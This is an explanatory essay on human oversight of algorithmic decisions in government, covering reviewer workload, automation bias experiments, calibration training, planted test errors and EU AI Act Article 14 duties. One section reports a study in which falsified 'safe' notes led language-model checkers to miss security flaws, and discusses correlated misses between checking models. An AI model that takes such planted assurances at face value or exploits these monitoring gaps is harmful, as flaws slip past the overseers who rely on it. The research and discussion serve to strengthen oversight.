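In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human review. Green argues that an agency can get around the first kind of policy by having someone approve the software's decisions without checking them, and that the other two kinds ask people to do things that research suggests they do badly. In London, for example, police judged three times as many live face-recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but frequently to jail defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing.

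Green also thinks these policies do harm. They reassure the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and they move the blame for its mistakes from the leaders who adopted it to frontline staff with little power. His main example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have passed it without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it can only support sentences that judges would have passed anyway.

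Strong evidence shows that people are unreliable overseers, but their review can still catch errors. Staff in European passenger screening reject most alerts, and Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania that found staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected without those rules.

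Green argues that more disagreement between reviewers and software doesn't mean better decisions. This is an objection to some guidance for agencies, under which reviewers who almost never disagree with the software don't count as really reviewing. Suppose software is right in 95 cases out of 100, and managers expect staff to overrule it ten times. Even if staff find all five errors, they will have to overturn five correct decisions to reach ten.

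Green proposes that agencies justify each system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and then obtain public approval. Requiring evidence makes sense even if he is too pessimistic about reviewers, because an agency that measures how well its review works will find out whether he is right.

### Fifty-eight seconds per alert

Before hiring reviewers, an agency can calculate how much time they will have for each alert. Suppose software raises 1,000 alerts a day and two reviewers work eight hours each. If they split the alerts and never take a break, they have just under 58 seconds for each one. If both have to judge every alert, each reviewer has just under 29 seconds for it.

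Opening the original record and phoning someone might take ten minutes. At that rate, the two reviewers could check 96 alerts a day, and the agency would need 21 reviewers to check all 1,000. The two could instead look at every alert for 20 seconds and use the remaining time for 62 full checks, but this works only if 20 seconds is enough to tell which alerts most need a full check.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises, and recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes. For the address software, that could mean no review for alerts on a map, where a mistake does little harm, and a full check before every raid. If the agency raids five addresses a day, the checks take 50 minutes.

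A shortage of time also calls for a different remedy from automation bias, because training reviewers to be more sceptical doesn't give them more time to check. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that errors caused by an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias. If Lavender's operators had no time to verify its targets, the paper argues, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use of the system.

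### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees a score first may just look for reasons it is right. The Mill Lane analyst could instead read the records and write down her own estimate before seeing the software's 0.7. If she wrote 0.4, she would have a reason to find out what caused the difference.

This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button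 to see the suggestion. These are the results for identifying the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut by a quarter the share of wrong suggestions that people followed. But when the AI was wrong, people using it with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, although a difference that small could be chance. If it is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy for any system that is wrong less than about one time in five. An agency might accept that loss when deciding whether to carry out a raid, because following a wrong output would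 do far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. On the stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is more worrying for a manager who relies on staff surveys. On the stricter measure, forcing significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong among people who enjoy mental effort, but not among other participants.

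### Asking what would defeat the conclusion

Judging a case before seeing the software's answer helps reviewers who would otherwise not look at the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call this failure to look weak automation bias. In strong automation bias, a person sees evidence against the software's answer and defers to the software anyway, as the officer in Reno did with a valid driving licence in front of him.

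They propose building some friction into the system to counter both forms. One of their tools, a *reflection machine*, prompts users to question their conclusions. The other uses *defeaters*, a term from philosophy for information that would undermine a belief. Some defeaters count directly against the claim, such as a neighbour's report of seeing the man from Mill Lane move out in May. Others only remove the reason for believing it, such as the discovery that all three databases copied the clinic's entry.

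A planning form could therefore ask, "What evidence would show that this address is out of date, and who has looked for it?" If nobody has looked, the analyst's answer would record a gap that the label "confirmed" would hide. But the case for these tools is philosophical, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test prompts of this kind. Staff might also soon start pasting in a stock answer if every form asked the same question.

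### Checking a source the system did not use

Some checks can't reveal an error however carefully people do them. Comparing the Mill Lane address with the clinic's record or another copy would show only that the software had copied it correctly. A useful check needs evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false.

Suppose the agency phones the landlord, who says the man still lives there. If landlords say this for 90 per cent of current tenants and 10 per cent of former tenants, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise from 7:3 to 21:1, a probability of 95 per cent, which is above the 91 per cent threshold for a raid. If the landlord says the man has left, the probability falls to 21 per cent. One call can justify the raid or rule it out, although it might warn the man that someone is looking for him.

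In Robert Dillon's case, the line-up was a weak check by this standard, and a call to his employer would have been a strong one.

### Scores, feedback and short courses

An independent reviewer may still be overconfident. To find out, an agency can have her state a probability for each judgement, record what happened, and calculate her Brier score. It can then test whether training improves the score.

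The best-known test of this kind took place in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers predicted political events, and the organisers randomly assigned some of them to a course in probability that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events have happened. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock reported in 2016 that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with the untrained group. A score of 0.200, for instance, would have fallen to between 0.178 and 0.188.

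That is a modest gain for very little effort. It may not carry over fully to an enforcement agency, because the forecasters were volunteers and their questions had clear outcomes. Forecasters who didn't take the course also received scores, so the comparison measures the effect of the course but not of scoring. Feedback doesn't always improve calibration, as the experiment with trainee doctors found.

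Outcome feedback can also mislead. If an agency visits only "confirmed" addresses, an analyst who rejects too many good ones won't learn about those mistakes. Occasional visits to a random sample of rejected addresses would reveal them.

There is less evidence on whether training helps people resist automation bias. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest such training could be effective, but Kahn and colleagues did not test a training course.

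### Test cases in the workload

Reviewers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who is given a wrong output only once a month may well miss it for the same reason.

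An agency can make errors less rare in reviewers' work by adding known ones. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A welfare agency could add invented claimants whose records contain a known mistake, then tell the reviewer immediately whether she found it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training for overseers. Mixing them into daily work would also let the agency measure how well reviewers catch errors.

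Suppose a reviewer handles 500 alerts a day, ten of which are planted errors. After 20 working days she has seen 200 planted errors. If she caught 160 of them, her detection rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The test has taken up 2 per cent of her time. A year of ordinary work might not produce enough known errors for such an estimate.

The planted cases have to resemble real errors. If every invented claimant has a birthday in the future, reviewers will learn to check birthdays. The agency also needs to plant cases in which the software is right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. And it must remove the invented cases before anyone acts on them or they enter another database.

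### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have tried to improve calibration with rules about wording. Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis, requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements. It also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent.

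The directive treats the likelihood of an event separately from the analyst's confidence in the basis for her judgement. Suppose two analysts each estimate that 70 per cent of addresses with a certain score are current. One has checked 400 addresses and found 280 current, and the other has checked ten and found seven. Together they then check 20 more and find only ten current. If each adds all 20 to her earlier results, the first estimate falls to 69 per cent and the second to 57. Both analysts initially gave the same likelihood, but the one who had checked only ten addresses should have had much less confidence in it.

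Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader might take "likely, with high confidence" to mean that the event is more than likely.

The rules would have helped with Mill Lane, since an analyst can't write "confirmed" for a judgement that is only "likely". But the ranges are too wide for some decisions. If a raid requires a probability of 91 per cent, "very likely" covers values both above and below the threshold, so the officer needs the number. A standard for wording also can't make the estimate accurate.

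### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach *structured analytic techniques*, which are set procedures meant to counter bias. Richards Heuer developed the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). It works roughly as follows:

1. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, such as that the shopkeeper is laundering money, that he is honest, or that an employee is using his account.
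2. She lists the evidence and makes a table with a row for each item and a column for each explanation.
3. She marks whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
4. She looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it and tries to reject the others.

The procedure makes her consider innocent explanations and notice evidence that fits all of them equally well. In its simplest form, though, it counts items without weighing them. Suppose three items are each nine tenths as probable if he is honest as if he is laundering money, so each counts slightly against honesty. A fourth item is 20 times as probable if he is honest. Counting favors guilt, by three items to one. If the two explanations started out equally likely, multiplying the ratios (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 20) gives odds of about 15 to 1 that he is honest.

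Controlled tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been disappointing. In a 2008 experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing belief, but only in participants without experience in intelligence analysis. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people.

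David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with colleagues who had not. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) studied 50 analysts, some of whom used ACH. The ACH users skipped some steps, the evidence that the method reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The two papers share researchers and probably participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

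These experiments used short, artificial problems, and ACH might be more useful in a long investigation, where a written table helps colleagues find the weak points. But the agencies teach it as a way to improve judgement, and researchers who looked for that benefit haven't found it.

Mandel and colleagues got better results with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged the estimates of several analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging works best when analysts make their estimates separately, which is another reason to collect estimates before a meeting.

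### A second AI model as the checker

A second language model could read all 1,000 alerts in full because it isn't limited to an eight-hour workday. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how well such models check the output of other software. Eleven model configurations from four vendors received pieces of code, some with a security flaw and some already repaired, along with notes from an analysis tool. The models had to classify the code as safe or unsafe.

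Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes. A false assurance described flawed code as having a safety check that it lacked, and a false alarm described repaired code as lacking a check that it had. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and accuracy rose for two models.

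Results from DeepSeek's deepseek-chat help to explain the difference. It disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When asked separately to check each claim, it refuted 79 per cent of the claims in the alarms and 76 per cent of those in the assurances. It could usually find the error, but seldom looked for one when given an assurance. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, called most code unsafe regardless of the notes.

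People who supervise such a model should therefore worry most about reassuring inputs, such as a record marked "verified". Telling the model to be careful may not help. The researchers' best wording of the instructions improved detection by 18 points on the code they used to choose it, but by only 8 points on new code, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. They had made the same mistake as an analyst who tries many patterns and reports the best one, and they discovered it by testing the wording on new code.

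A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim in the notes with the code, then judged the code in a second request that listed the refuted claims. When the notes contained false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection of flaws rose from 54 to 66 per cent on new code. For Alibaba's qwen-plus it rose from 78 to 84 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of requests, but that is still far fewer than 21 reviewers would need.

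These results may not transfer to other kinds of checking. The model could refute each false note by reading the code, but rereading the clinic's record would not reveal that the man had moved. A checking model, like a person, needs access to another source.

Two models may also miss the same errors. If each misses 10 per cent of errors, one error in 100 gets past both when their misses are independent, but ten in 100 do when they miss the same ones. In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI agent from a different model family audit the first agents' work, and they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. An agency can measure the overlap by giving both models the same planted test cases.

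### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), this restriction depends on whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including many used in policing, migration and welfare. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover Lavender or Maven.

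The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires a system's supplier to enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that overseers must be able to disregard the output or stop the system, and that the organisation using it must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

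*EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains that, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires two people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks can catch more errors. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong matches, a quarter get through, but if the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and catches only a fifth of the wrong matches the first missed, 40 per cent get through. The rule has exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most harm.

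These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says that law entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that are intended for public authorities and already in use when the duties begin.

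### Can a regulator test oversight?

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Awareness may not prevent errors. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message had just heard a reminder of the other signs of a fire. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, which attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

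Researchers have tried to define the duty in terms an inspector can check. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks Article 14 down into questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case, how the organisation trains overseers, and whether they can correct an output themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An inspector can check the overseer's powers and access from documents, but not whether she stays attentive throughout the working day.

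A performance test would cover that too. An inspector could plant 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones in the normal workload of two agencies with identical training and manuals. If reviewers stopped 85 of the wrong outputs at one agency and 12 at the other, the difference would be obvious, even though both agencies could truthfully answer a questionnaire the same way. The inspector would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable, since Article 14 sets no figure.
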